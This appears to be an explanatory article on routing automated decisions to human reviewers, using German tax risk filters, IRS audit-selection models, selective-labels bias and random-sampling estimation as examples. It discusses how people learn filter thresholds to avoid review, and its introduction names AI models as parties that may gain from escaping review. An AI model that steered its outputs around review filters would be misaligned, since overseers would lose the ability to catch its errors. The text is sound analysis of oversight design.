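# Random selection and secret criteria in sending automated decisions to human reviewers

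## How automated decisions reach a human reviewer

Escalation means sending a human reviewer a case that software would otherwise decide alone. Tax offices escalate returns, customs services escalate shipments, and companies that run AI systems escalate some of those systems' outputs. Reviewers have time for only a fraction of the cases, so organisations must choose which ones to review. Most use a risk filter, which is software that gives each case a risk score and applies thresholds to select cases for review. The score is a number or flag that estimates how likely an error is or how serious it would be.

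People who learn what triggers the filter can avoid review. A taxpayer who knows that claims above a certain sum get checked can claim slightly less, whether or not the lower figure is accurate. Two common remedies are to select some cases at random, whatever their score, and to keep the filter's workings secret. A single subsection of German tax law contains both, and German auditors have described in unusual detail how the arrangement works in practice. It raises questions that apply to anyone who can shape a case and may gain if nobody reviews it, including taxpayers, tax advisers, users of AI systems and AI models themselves.

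### One return, step by step

An employee might claim the drive to the office, a study at home and a laptop as work expenses on her income tax return. She and her husband might also rent out a flat.

Her return must first be in digital form. Most people file through ELSTER, the tax administration's electronic filing system. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, 78 percent of returns came in that way in 2024, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). Officials scan or type in the rest. Taxpayers now keep most receipts at home and produce them on request, so the software works mostly with figures in numbered fields and data reported directly by employers, insurers and pension funds. The office can replace one of her figures with a reported one without asking her first, but the tax notice must point out the change.

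The Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012) gives one of the fullest public descriptions of the filter that tax returns then pass through. For this report to parliament, staff of the federal audit office examined employees' returns for 2009 in seven tax offices. The filter worked mainly with thresholds, sending a note to an official if a claim exceeded a fixed sum or differed too much from the previous year's figure. It also picked out some first-time claims, a portion of them only above a certain value, and compared entries with one another. The auditors give the example of an employee who claims a home office but reports as many trips to work as someone without one, which triggers a note.

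The laptop is handled differently. She enters it under work equipment, explains it in a text box and adds it to a total. The 2009 filter could not process the text box. It checked only the total and let the claim through if that was below the threshold, whatever the explanation said. The auditors found that car insurance had been claimed this way. They remarked that the thresholds in effect worked like statutory lump sums, which anyone could deduct without giving a reason.

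Eight years later the basic design had changed little. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, again describes a filter that reacts to first-time items and to large departures from the previous year. In its reply to the auditors, the state's tax administration added that it also considers the taxpayer's behavior in earlier filings when it sorts returns into risk classes.

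If the filter finds nothing, the computer issues the assessment notice and no official ever reads the return. If it finds something, the return goes to an official with a note naming the item to check, and the official normally checks only that item. An official may therefore ask the employee about her study but leave the laptop and the mileage as she declared them. The following year, the filter treats the checked figure as verified and compares the new one with it, so if the official accepted an inflated figure, that figure becomes the baseline for later years.

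In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, software processed 12.6 percent of income tax cases with no human involvement in 2022, 12.9 percent in 2023 and 15.9 percent in 2024. A government reply to the state parliament puts the share at 18 percent for 2025. The software accepts a much larger share of individual claims, since a return can stop for one figure while all the others pass. In the Bundesrechnungshof's sample, the filter raised no note on 76 percent of the commuting claims and 85 percent of the claims for work equipment and miscellaneous expenses.

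Outsiders can only partly tell how sophisticated the software is. Braun Binder (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, presumed that the German systems use artificial intelligence, but noted that their technical details are secret. But according to the government's reply, the rule-based risk system alone produces the automatic cases in Baden-Württemberg, and no AI application triggers them. North Rhine-Westphalia has been testing its own AI tool alongside the filter since May 2025. It has since widened the pilot, according to Gestaltende Steuerberatung's *KI in der Steuerveranlagung* (2026), a report in a journal for tax advisers. The tool looks for patterns which suggest that a return needs no check and can be processed automatically. It is meant to reduce the number of returns sent to human reviewers, leaving them more time for complicated ones.

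### Why the filters came in

German tax offices make about 38 million assessments a year, including business taxes, more than 21 million of them for employees' returns. Officials were already short of time before the filters were introduced. *Steuervollzug und Prüfung der Steuereinnahmen*, an auditor's account of the period, puts the time available for each return at twenty minutes or less. Tax law also changed often. The Bundesrechnungshof counted 48 statutes amending the income tax act between 2006 and 2010, about one every five weeks.

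To clear backlogs, some offices held "green weeks" or "wave-through days", during which officials accepted the figures in a certain group of returns without any check. By 2006 several states had begun testing automatic filters instead, so that a computer would settle the low-risk returns and officials would spend the time saved on the others. By 2012 every state was using an essentially uniform system for employees' returns, which the states regarded as the only way to keep meeting their legal duty with the staff they had.

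The Bundesrechnungshof thought the filter, at least in its 2012 form, was no improvement on the green weeks. A threshold lets the same kind of claim through every year, not just for a limited period. The Federal Ministry of Finance answered that the offices could not look at every return, that the filter made the best use of the available staff, and that a fairly low remaining risk was acceptable in minor cases. The auditors partly agreed. They considered a filter suitable in principle, provided that parliament simplified the law enough for software to check most claims, and they wanted people to look at whatever the software could not judge.

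### The rules since 2017

The filters ran for years before the tax code mentioned them. An act of July 2016, in force since 1 January 2017, gave them a legal basis in section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, the *Abgabenordnung* (1976), which governs tax procedure in general. The version amended in February 2026 still contains the provision. It allows revenue authorities to use automated "risk management systems" when they judge whether a return needs further investigation, with due regard to the cost of administration. Any such system must meet four minimum requirements:

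1. Random selection picks "a sufficient number of cases" for comprehensive examination by officials.
2. Officials examine the matters that the system has singled out as needing examination.
3. Officials are able to select cases for comprehensive examination themselves.
4. The authorities regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

The wording distinguishes cases from matters. A return selected at random or by an official requires a comprehensive examination, while a return flagged by the filter requires an examination of the flagged matters.

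The Code does not quantify "sufficient". The administration sets the random share, the percentage of cases selected at random, and had already set it at 2 percent in its working concept before the statute existed. Rhineland-Palatinate used 3 percent for a while, then lowered it to 2 percent, the level in the other states, from the 2018 tax year. The state handles more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the change reduced the number of randomly selected returns by roughly 13,000 a year, to about 26,000.

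Joint working groups of the federal government and the states carry out the regular review. They refine the notes, adjust the rules and try to cover risks that the filter has missed. In Rhineland-Palatinate, most of the analyses used in this work concern the randomly selected returns. The quality of the whole system therefore depends a good deal on how carefully officials examine a small number of returns that the filter did not flag.

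The law bars the authorities from publishing details of the systems if publication could endanger "the uniformity and lawfulness of taxation". The public can know that the systems use a filter and a random draw, since both are in the statute. The secret criteria are the features, weights and thresholds. Critics of the clause before it became law included the judges Lutter and Kreth (2015), who objected to the power it gave the executive, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which wanted the secret part kept to a minimum in case it leaked.

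Taxpayers can also ask for an official to handle their return. Section 155(4) permits a fully automatic assessment only if there is no cause for an official to handle the individual case. Section 150(7) requires every return that could end in such an assessment to include a field where taxpayers can explain why they think an official should handle it. An entry in that field counts as cause, so if the employee writes there that she is unsure whether her study qualifies, an official will handle her return, whatever its risk score.

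### Five routes to a reviewer

A German tax return can therefore reach an official in five ways: through a flag, random selection, a periodic check, an official's own choice or the taxpayer's request. These differ most in how much the taxpayer can influence them.

Most of what officials do under the system is targeted review, which follows a flag. It concentrates effort where the filter predicts errors. But the filter computes its flags largely from figures that taxpayers supply and can change. The Ministry of Finance was aware of this, and when the auditors asked for longer forms with more questions for the software to check, it objected that the extra questions would lead taxpayers to adapt their answers.

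In random selection, every case has a known probability above zero of being selected, and nothing the employee enters changes hers. At 2 percent, she can expect a comprehensive examination about once in fifty years. The administration's concept used the draw to make the filter unpredictable and to assure its quality. German law also uses chance elsewhere in tax procedure. A tax office may require a return prepared by a tax adviser to be filed early because an automated draw selected it. The order must state that reason but needs no other justification.

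The periodic check sent certain items, such as commuting claims, to an official at set intervals, for instance every four years, even though the filter had rated them low-risk in the past. It was meant to find out whether the declared facts still held, since people don't always tell the tax office when they move house or change jobs. The Bundesrechnungshof found that some of these checks had their own thresholds, so a small commuting claim could go unexamined indefinitely. Taxpayers can also work out a fixed interval from experience, though the auditors did not report anyone doing so.

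Officials can also select a return for review on their own initiative. The ministry cited this option as a safeguard in 2012, and the Code now guarantees it, but it probably has little practical effect. The auditors found that officials used it only in isolated cases. They pointed out that an official must look at a return before marking it as suspicious, while the filter exists so that officials don't have to look. Officials used to see returns when typing in paper ones, but electronic filing removes that opportunity.

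Taxpayers alone decide whether to request human review through the free-text field. This option protects people who fear that the software will misjudge their circumstances, or who want to be open about a doubtful claim, but people hiding income will leave the field empty.

### False positives and false negatives

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case it flags that contains no error of the kind it is meant to catch. A false negative is a case it passes that does contain such an error. The table shows a made-up filter applied to 1,000 returns.

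| | Error in the return | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the return | 90 | 60 (false positives) | 150 |
| Filter passes the return | 110 (false negatives) | 740 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Three percentages describe this filter and are easy to confuse. Forty percent of its flags are false (60 of 150), and it misses 55 percent of the errors (110 of 200). Yet only 13 percent of the returns it passes contain an error (110 of 850), which sounds much better. Lowering the thresholds moves returns from the second row into the first, which catches more errors but usually gives officials more sound returns to read.

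The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Besteuerung von Einkünften aus Vermietung und Verpachtung* (2024), an audit of how the state taxes rental income, documents false positives. When a taxpayer lets a property for the first time, the filter issues a note that calls for a full check of the rental schedule. The auditors looked at 566 such notes and found that in 269 the property was not newly let. Often the taxpayer had left out or mistyped the property's reference number. Switching from joint to separate assessment was another cause, and it could easily affect the employee and her husband. Each would get a new tax number, and because the filter cannot match records across tax numbers, it would treat the flat they have let for years as newly let.

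The auditors estimated that about 17,000 of the 36,000 notes issued statewide each year were false. Even at five minutes each, handling these takes the working time of one full-time official. Each false note also suppressed more specific notes that would have helped with the rental schedule. The state's tax administration knew of the problem but chose to accept it until a better system could match the records, because cutting back the notes risked losing tax. That choice is defensible, since an unnecessary check takes minutes, while rental income that is first recorded wrongly can stay wrong for decades because owners write off buildings over up to fifty years.

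The best figures here for false negatives come from the Bundesrechnungshof. Its auditors used a route planner to check the distances in commuting claims that the filter had passed. In 52 percent of these claims, the distance or the number of working days was clearly too high, and doubtful deductions averaged 333 euros per case. Among passed claims for work equipment and miscellaneous expenses, 60 percent contained entries that did not amount to a valid deduction, worth 155 euros on average. The tax lost was only a fraction of these sums, and the sample came from seven offices. The percentages correspond to the 110 out of 850 in the table. They do not show what share of all errors the filter missed, because that would also require a count of the errors among the flagged claims.

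The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily they are noticed. An official who opens a wrongly flagged return soon sees that the flag was a mistake, and the tax office can count such cases. Nobody opens a return that the filter has wrongly passed unless another route sends it to an official or an auditor checks it. An official who does examine it may still miss the error, since the audit offices have repeatedly found that officials overlook errors in the returns they examine.

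Many of the errors in these samples may have been honest mistakes, such as misjudging a distance, putting insurance in the wrong box or forgetting a reference number. Someone who inflates a claim on purpose, unlike a taxpayer who makes such a mistake, is trying to avoid the routes that lead to a reviewer. It therefore matters which of the five routes still works when people are trying to avoid review.

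## Risk scores and the errors they cannot see

A risk score is calculated only from the recorded features of a case, such as the figures on a tax return. Two returns with the same recorded features get the same score, even if one taxpayer is honest and the other is not. At best, then, a score is right on average across all the cases that share those features.

### Three things a score can estimate

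"Risk" sounds like one quantity, but a score may estimate any of these:

- the probability of error, meaning the share of cases with these features that contain one
- the expected amount at stake, which is that probability times the average size of the error when there is one
- the expected yield per hour of review, which is the expected amount times the reviewer detection rate (the probability that a reviewer finds an error that is present), divided by the hours a review takes

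The table applies them to three invented returns, assuming for now that reviewers find every error.

| Return | Probability of error | Average error, if any | Expected amount | Hours of review | Yield per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 80% | €200 | €160 | 1 | €160 |
| Landlord | 40% | €1,500 | €600 | 2 | €300 |
| Business owner | 10% | €20,000 | €2,000 | 20 | €100 |

The commuter comes first by probability, the business owner by amount and the landlord by yield. In 20 hours, an office could review one such business owner for an expected €2,000, twenty commuters for €3,200 or ten landlords for €6,000. The ranking by yield also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they find only half the errors in rental schedules, the landlord's yield drops to €150 an hour and the commuter ranks first.

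An office that mainly wants revenue will probably prefer to rank by yield. But nine out of ten reviews of business owners like this one would disturb someone who had made no mistake, so an office that wants to avoid this has a reason to rank by probability.

### DIF and the newer American models

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a computer score called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF) since 1969. The main public source on DIF and its successors is *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, a May 2025 audit by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). DIF is based on discriminant analysis, a statistical method used to find the weights on case features that best separate bad cases from good ones, given cases with known outcomes. The IRS gets those outcomes from research audits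 of randomly selected returns. A higher score means a return looks more worth examining, and staff receive returns in descending order of score.

DIF accounted for about 29 percent of the cases that field examiners in the IRS division for individuals and small businesses closed in fiscal year 2023. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS's selection algorithm has historically been a classifier. It predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported, so its output is closer to a probability of error than to an amount misreported.

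The newer models work without known outcomes. The IRS trains them on the current year's returns to model how the lines of a return usually relate to one another. One model for individual returns computes an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in and compares it with the reported amount. A larger gap gives the line a higher risk score. The examiner receives the return with the three most suspicious issues and can ignore them or add others.

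This model replaced employees who read the returns DIF had picked and decided what to examine. Their decisions differed even when they got the same returns. The IRS moved 14 of them to examination work and estimates that this could add about $26 million a year in assessments.

The IRS uses similar models to look for anomalies in the returns of corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets and of very large partnerships. By April 2024 it had selected 82 partnership returns that its model rated as high-risk. The partnerships averaged more than $10 billion in assets.

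Anomalies are an imperfect sign of error. A family with huge medical bills may file an unusual but accurate return, while someone who invents ordinary-looking figures produces no anomaly. The expected amounts also come from returns that themselves contain errors. If most café owners leave out a fifth of their cash takings, leaving out a fifth looks normal. That would be a blind spot, a kind of error that the risk filter systematically fails to flag.

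The IRS has also piloted a model that adds up the risk across a whole return and could help decide which individuals to examine. The pilot results suggested that using it would bring in more dollars per hour of examination, but also lead to more examinations that end with no change to the tax. Better software alone won't resolve this conflict between yield and probability. The commissioner had told Congress in February 2024 that AI could reduce no-change audits, which burden people who have done nothing wrong. By the time of the audit, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

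### What the auditors found missing

TIGTA criticized the IRS for making too little use of its examiners' findings. The newer models learn from current returns and do not always use past examination results, partly because those results come too late. The earliest examinations of 2021 individual returns began in October 2022, and few had closed when the model was last run for that year in February 2023. Corporate examinations take more than a year on average. TIGTA accepted this explanation but thought closed cases could still improve later versions by showing which recommended issues never lead to an adjustment and which issues examiners keep adding successfully on their own.

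The more serious finding was that the IRS had no adequate process for telling whether the models do better than the methods they replaced. Its tests before launch varied in rigor. It compared the model for individual returns with human classifiers in a controlled pilot. It tested the corporate model only on past examination results, and tested the partnership model without a pilot. It made no ongoing comparison after launch, and the division in charge of the corporate model had no specific data on how its examinations had turned out.

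The IRS agreed to set up monitoring, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. It was already reviewing a sample of partnership returns that the model had rated as free of risk, which can uncover false negatives.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025, up from 10 the agency reported in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, lists 43 of the 126 under tax compliance and fraud detection, with 18 of them in operation. Most of these produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the case.

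Meanwhile, the IRS's research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Officials told GAO that cuts to enforcement staff would mean fewer audits and so less data on audit outcomes, perhaps too little to train new models reliably or to retrain old ones when the law changes. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritizing returns because nobody would be left to conduct the audits.

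### Outcomes are known only for reviewed cases

Even with plenty of audits, targeted review doesn't show whether the unreviewed returns were wrong. In 2017 the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem, a label being the known outcome that a model learns from. Their main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge wants to know whether a defendant, if released, would fail to appear for trial or commit another crime, but nobody finds out if the judge keeps the defendant in jail.

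In tax the gap is on the other side, since the missing outcomes belong to the people whom the office left alone. What the office wants to know is

P(error | features),

the probability of an error given what is on the return. Results from targeted review instead give it

P(error found | features, reviewed).

A return's risk score can differ from its actual chance of containing an error because reviewers overlook some errors. The two can also differ because officials pick returns using information that isn't in the data, such as a tip or a familiar name. The returns they pick then contain more errors than others with the same data, and a model trained on them will overestimate the risk of error in the rest.

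For a kind of return that nobody ever reviews, the second quantity is undefined. A model can only extrapolate from other kinds of returns, which may or may not work, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. Standard statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of being selected.

Later work has not removed that requirement. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an algorithm's performance can be estimated exactly if selection depends only on recorded features and every kind of case has a real chance of selection. If the people selecting cases know more than the data show, performance can in general only be narrowed to a range, and the paper derives such ranges for particular ways of counting errors.

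A hypothetical tax office shows how a blind spot can survive retraining. The office receives 10,000 returns a year in four groups and can review 1,000. It reviews the group with the highest risk score, and its reviewers find every error in the returns they check. At the end of each year, the office replaces that group's score with the error rate the reviewers found, and the other groups keep their old scores. The score for online sellers dates from a time when few people sold goods online and the sums were small.

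| Group | Returns | True error rate | Score at start | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental income | 1,000 | 24% | 30% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Home office | 1,000 | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Online sales | 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wages only | 7,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the first year the office reviews the landlords, finds 240 errors and lowers their score to 24 percent. Home offices now have the highest score. In the second year the office reviews those, finds 200 errors and lowers their score to 20 percent. In the third year the landlords have the highest score again, and the office finds an error rate of exactly 24 percent, as their score predicted.

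Retraining has corrected the scores for landlords and home offices, which were too high, because the office reviewed returns from both groups. Any test on reviewed returns would therefore show a well-calibrated model. But online sellers, who make 400 errors a year, more than any other group, still have a score of 5 percent because their returns aren't reviewed. The office would review them only if the error rates of landlords and home offices both fell below 5 percent. If its database records unreviewed returns as correct, which is an easy mistake to make, the sellers' score will fall further with each retraining.

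Real models are less rigid than this because they apply patterns from one kind of tax return to another. That might raise the online sellers' score, or lower it if the sellers otherwise resemble people who live on wages.

The problem affects testing a model as well as training it. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve. The IRS's test of its corporate model on past examination results has this weakness. It can show how the model would have ranked the returns that earlier methods picked, but not whether the model would have found bad returns that those methods missed.

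DIF largely avoids the problem of selective labels because its outcomes come from randomly selected returns. The anomaly models avoid it too, but only because they don't use outcomes. If the IRS follows the inspector general's advice and feeds examination results back into them, the models should get better at finding the kinds of errors that examiners already look for. But the feedback will also introduce the problem of selective labels unless it includes some randomly selected returns.

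### How the choice of target decides who gets audited

A score can also go wrong by predicting the wrong thing accurately. The best evidence concerns race and comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), in which Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million US returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of them. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated from names and neighborhoods how likely each taxpayer was to be Black. They then calculated the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it. They checked this using North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their race.

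The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the IRS pays even if they owe no tax. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. They had higher audit rates at every level of underreported tax, so differences in underreporting did not explain the gap.

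Selection for most of these audits was automatic and did not use race, so the researchers looked at what the selection was designed to find. They used nearly 72,000 research audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, which avoided the selective labels problem, and treated the credit claimants among them as the whole population. They ranked these returns in four ways and simulated audits from the top of each ranking until they reached the actual audit rate for claimants, about 1.45 percent. Two rankings used the true errors, which no tax office could know in advance, and the other two used a machine-learning model's predictions.

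| Ranking of credit claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

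Black claimants get fewer audits than others when the aim is to find all underreported tax, but more when the aim is to find wrongly claimed credits. The model that predicts overclaimed credits comes close to what the IRS actually did, and the stated purpose of the main IRS program for auditing claimants is to find people who don't qualify for such credits.

The reason is that people make different kinds of errors. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules, for instance because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year, and such errors are more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest amounts of missing tax come from business owners, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit. A score for overclaimed credits ranks these owners too low because much of what they owe is ordinary income tax.

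The target explains only part of the gap. A perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would produce a difference of 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that part of the rest comes from data that predict less well for Black taxpayers. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the father's name is missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim. Old scores may also contribute. According to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, GAO found that some risk scores in the same IRS program vary by sex and had not been updated since 2001.

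Switching from predicted credits to predicted total underreporting would make the average audit more expensive, because it would raise the share of audits that involve claimants with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent. Auditing one of these claimants costs the IRS about $370 in examiners' time, against $23 for other claimants, whom it mostly audits by mail. Each audit would therefore cost at most about $350 more, and it would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. The cheaper audits by mail still find more on average per dollar of examiners' time, so ranking returns by expected amount and by yield per hour gives different results here, as it did for the three invented returns. The researchers concluded that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but that in the short run the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

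### Scores against inspectors and against chance

An office might do better to let experienced people choose cases instead of using a score. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Senegal that compared the two approaches. Tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit program, and a transparent scoring formula selected the other half. The formula combined signs of discrepancies and anomalies in firms' data, and *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes it in more detail.

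The inspectors were clearly better than the formula at choosing whom to audit. Audits selected by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. They detected 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, as people often hope will happen when officials have less discretion. The researchers estimated that even a machine-learning model would have raised the evasion detected only moderately. They attributed the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

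The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Another version of the paper by Bachas and colleagues puts it at 89 percent, though the 47 percent figure also appears in the replication files that the World Bank released in 2026. The experiment also does not show that the formula was worse than chance, because the full audits included no randomly selected group. The plan for the simpler desk audits did reserve 10 percent for random selection, according to *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021).

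In the same country, however, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found in *Discretion versus algorithms* that algorithms valued property for tax purposes more accurately than officials did, because the officials knew too little. The results may differ largely because anyone can record a building's size and location, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the data.

Where the data are richer, scores can improve on human selection of audits too. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, uses the returns and audits of sole proprietors in Italy. The researchers had no random audits and had to train their algorithm on cases that officials had chosen, so they developed a method to deal with that selection. Replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with the same number chosen by the algorithm would raise detected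 evasion by as much as 38 percent.

Random selection is easier to outperform, and a decent risk score usually does so by a wide margin. The American research audits allow a direct comparison. Among all claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, about 34 percent of Black taxpayers and 19 percent of others wrongly filed as head of household, a status with lower tax, so a random draw would find a rate between the two. Among the returns selected by the model for overclaimed credits, the rate was 62 percent, roughly two to three times as high. Nearly all of these returns lacked substantial business income, and such returns are cheap to audit, so the higher rate did not come from spending more on each case.

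Risk scores don't always beat random selection, and an office can't assume that its own score does just because it is complicated. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients using a great deal of personal data, including the length of their last relationship, but the result was little better than random selection, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

A risk score can also find more errors than random selection while missing a large group of them. In the invented tax office, reviews selected by the score found 200 to 240 errors a year, while 1,000 reviews drawn at random would have found about 98. About 40 of those would have been among the online sellers, where the reviews selected by the score found none.

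## Random selection as a way to measure errors

If the invented tax office had found 40 errors in about 100 random reviews of online sellers, it could have concluded that a score of 5 percent was badly wrong and estimated the sellers' total number of errors. This method works only if the office draws the cases properly.

### What makes a selection random

Random selection requires every return to have a known chance of being selected. A computer can assign each return a random number between 0 and 1 and send the return to an official if the number is below 0.02. The chance can differ between groups. An office can select one in ten landlords and one in a hundred employees, as long as it records which probability applied to each person.

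People often call a selection random when it is only unplanned. Someone who pulls a few files out of a cabinet may avoid the thick ones without noticing, and nobody can work out afterwards how likely a thick file was to be picked. An experienced official who instead picks returns that look odd may find many errors, as the inspectors in Senegal did, but their error rate is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary returns.

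Periodic checks, such as the German review of commuting claims every four years, aren't random either, because the schedule determines which claims are reviewed in a given year. But taking every fiftieth return is random selection if the office draws the starting number by lot, because each return then has a one-in-fifty chance of being chosen.

Which cases go into the draw also matters. An office that draws only from flagged returns gives every other return a zero probability of selection, so it learns nothing about what the filter misses. Even after a sound draw, the recorded probabilities are no longer correct if officials may swap a complicated return for an easier one.

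### Weighting each case by its probability

With known probabilities, the office can work back from the cases it reviewed to all the cases it received. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It divides the result of each reviewed case by that case's probability of selection and adds everything up:

estimated errors = sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over all reviewed cases

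Here yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer finds an error in case i and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the draw selects case i. To estimate the total amount of money in error instead of the number of errors, the office uses the amount of the error as yᵢ. An error in a return that had a one-in-fifty chance of being selected counts as 50 errors, because for every such return in the sample there are on average 49 others that nobody reviewed.

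The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated draws equals the true value. Case i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then contributes yᵢ / pᵢ, so its average contribution is pᵢ × yᵢ / pᵢ, which equals yᵢ. This holds however the errors are distributed and however the filter works, but every pᵢ must be known and greater than zero. A case that cannot be selected contributes zero even if it contains an error, and if pᵢ is unknown, the office cannot calculate yᵢ / pᵢ. A random draw therefore avoids the selective labels problem that affects targeted review.

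Suppose an office randomly selects one in ten returns from 1,000 landlords and one in a hundred from 7,000 employees. It finds 24 errors among the 100 landlords' returns and one among the 70 employees' returns. The raw error rate is 25 out of 170, or about 15 percent. Weighting each error by the number of returns it represents gives an estimate of 24 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 340 errors in 8,000 returns, or 4.3 percent. If the true error rates are 24 percent for landlords and 2 percent for employees, there are 380 errors in total, so the weighted estimate is much closer than the raw rate. But it also varies a lot by chance, since one more error among the sampled employees would have raised it from 340 to 440.

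### A million decisions

Suppose software makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. The filter flags 100,000, which officials review, and passes the other 900,000. The office randomly selects 2 percent of the passed cases, which gives officials another 18,000 to review. If 1 percent of the passed decisions contain errors and the officials overlook none, they will find about 180. Each counts as 50 errors because the office selected one in every 50 passed cases, so the office estimates that the filter passed about 9,000 errors.

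Another draw would have given a slightly different number. For an error rate r estimated from n reviews, the 95 percent interval is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With r at 1 percent and n at 18,000, the margin of error is plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, which puts the number of errors among the unflagged cases between about 7,700 and 10,300. The office can also calculate the share of all errors that the filter misses, which was not possible with the German auditors' figures. If officials found errors in 10,000 of the flagged cases, the filter missed 9,000 of 19,000 errors, or 47 percent. Allowing for chance in the draw, the share is between about 44 and 51 percent.

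The formula includes the number of reviews but not the number of decisions. With 18,000 random reviews, an office would get practically the same precision for 90 million passed decisions as for 900,000. A small office that draws 2 percent of 5,000 returns reviews 100 and, at the same error rate, will most likely find one error or none. A fixed percentage such as the German 2 percent therefore doesn't determine how precise the measurement is.

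Precision also depends heavily on how common the errors are.

| True error rate | Errors among 900,000 passed cases | Expected finds in 18,000 reviews | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 180 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 18 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 0.18 | 83% |

Suppose grave errors, the kind that could bankrupt someone, occur once in 100,000 decisions. At that rate, nine are among the passed cases, and five times out of six the officials will find none. If they find one, its weight of 50 makes the estimate more than five times too high.

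A sample with no grave errors still puts a limit on the likely error rate. If the true rate were 1 in 6,000, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 18,000 reviews, so the office can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. (Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives roughly this limit.) But a rate just below 1 in 6,000 would still mean almost 150 grave errors a year. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the nine, officials would need to review about 255,000 passed cases, or 28 percent of them.

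Random review measures common errors well, but it is a poor way to measure rare disasters. An office can raise the probability of selection where it thinks disasters are most likely, though this helps only if it has some idea where to look. The estimator will still work with the unequal weights.

### The National Research Program

Since tax year 2001, the IRS has measured errors by random selection through its National Research Program, which produces the research audits it uses to build DIF. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes the traditional method, in which the IRS groups individual returns by features such as reported income, self-employment and claimed credits, then draws returns at random from each group. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that examiners check these returns almost line by line, while ordinary audits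 focus on specific issues.

The IRS uses the results of its random audits to update the models that select ordinary audits and to estimate both the tax credits it wrongly pays out and the tax gap. The gross tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated it at $496 billion a year, about 15 percent of all tax owed. Individuals who understated their income tax accounted for $278 billion of this. Examiners had detected only $145 billion of that $278 billion, and the IRS added the rest to allow for errors they had missed.

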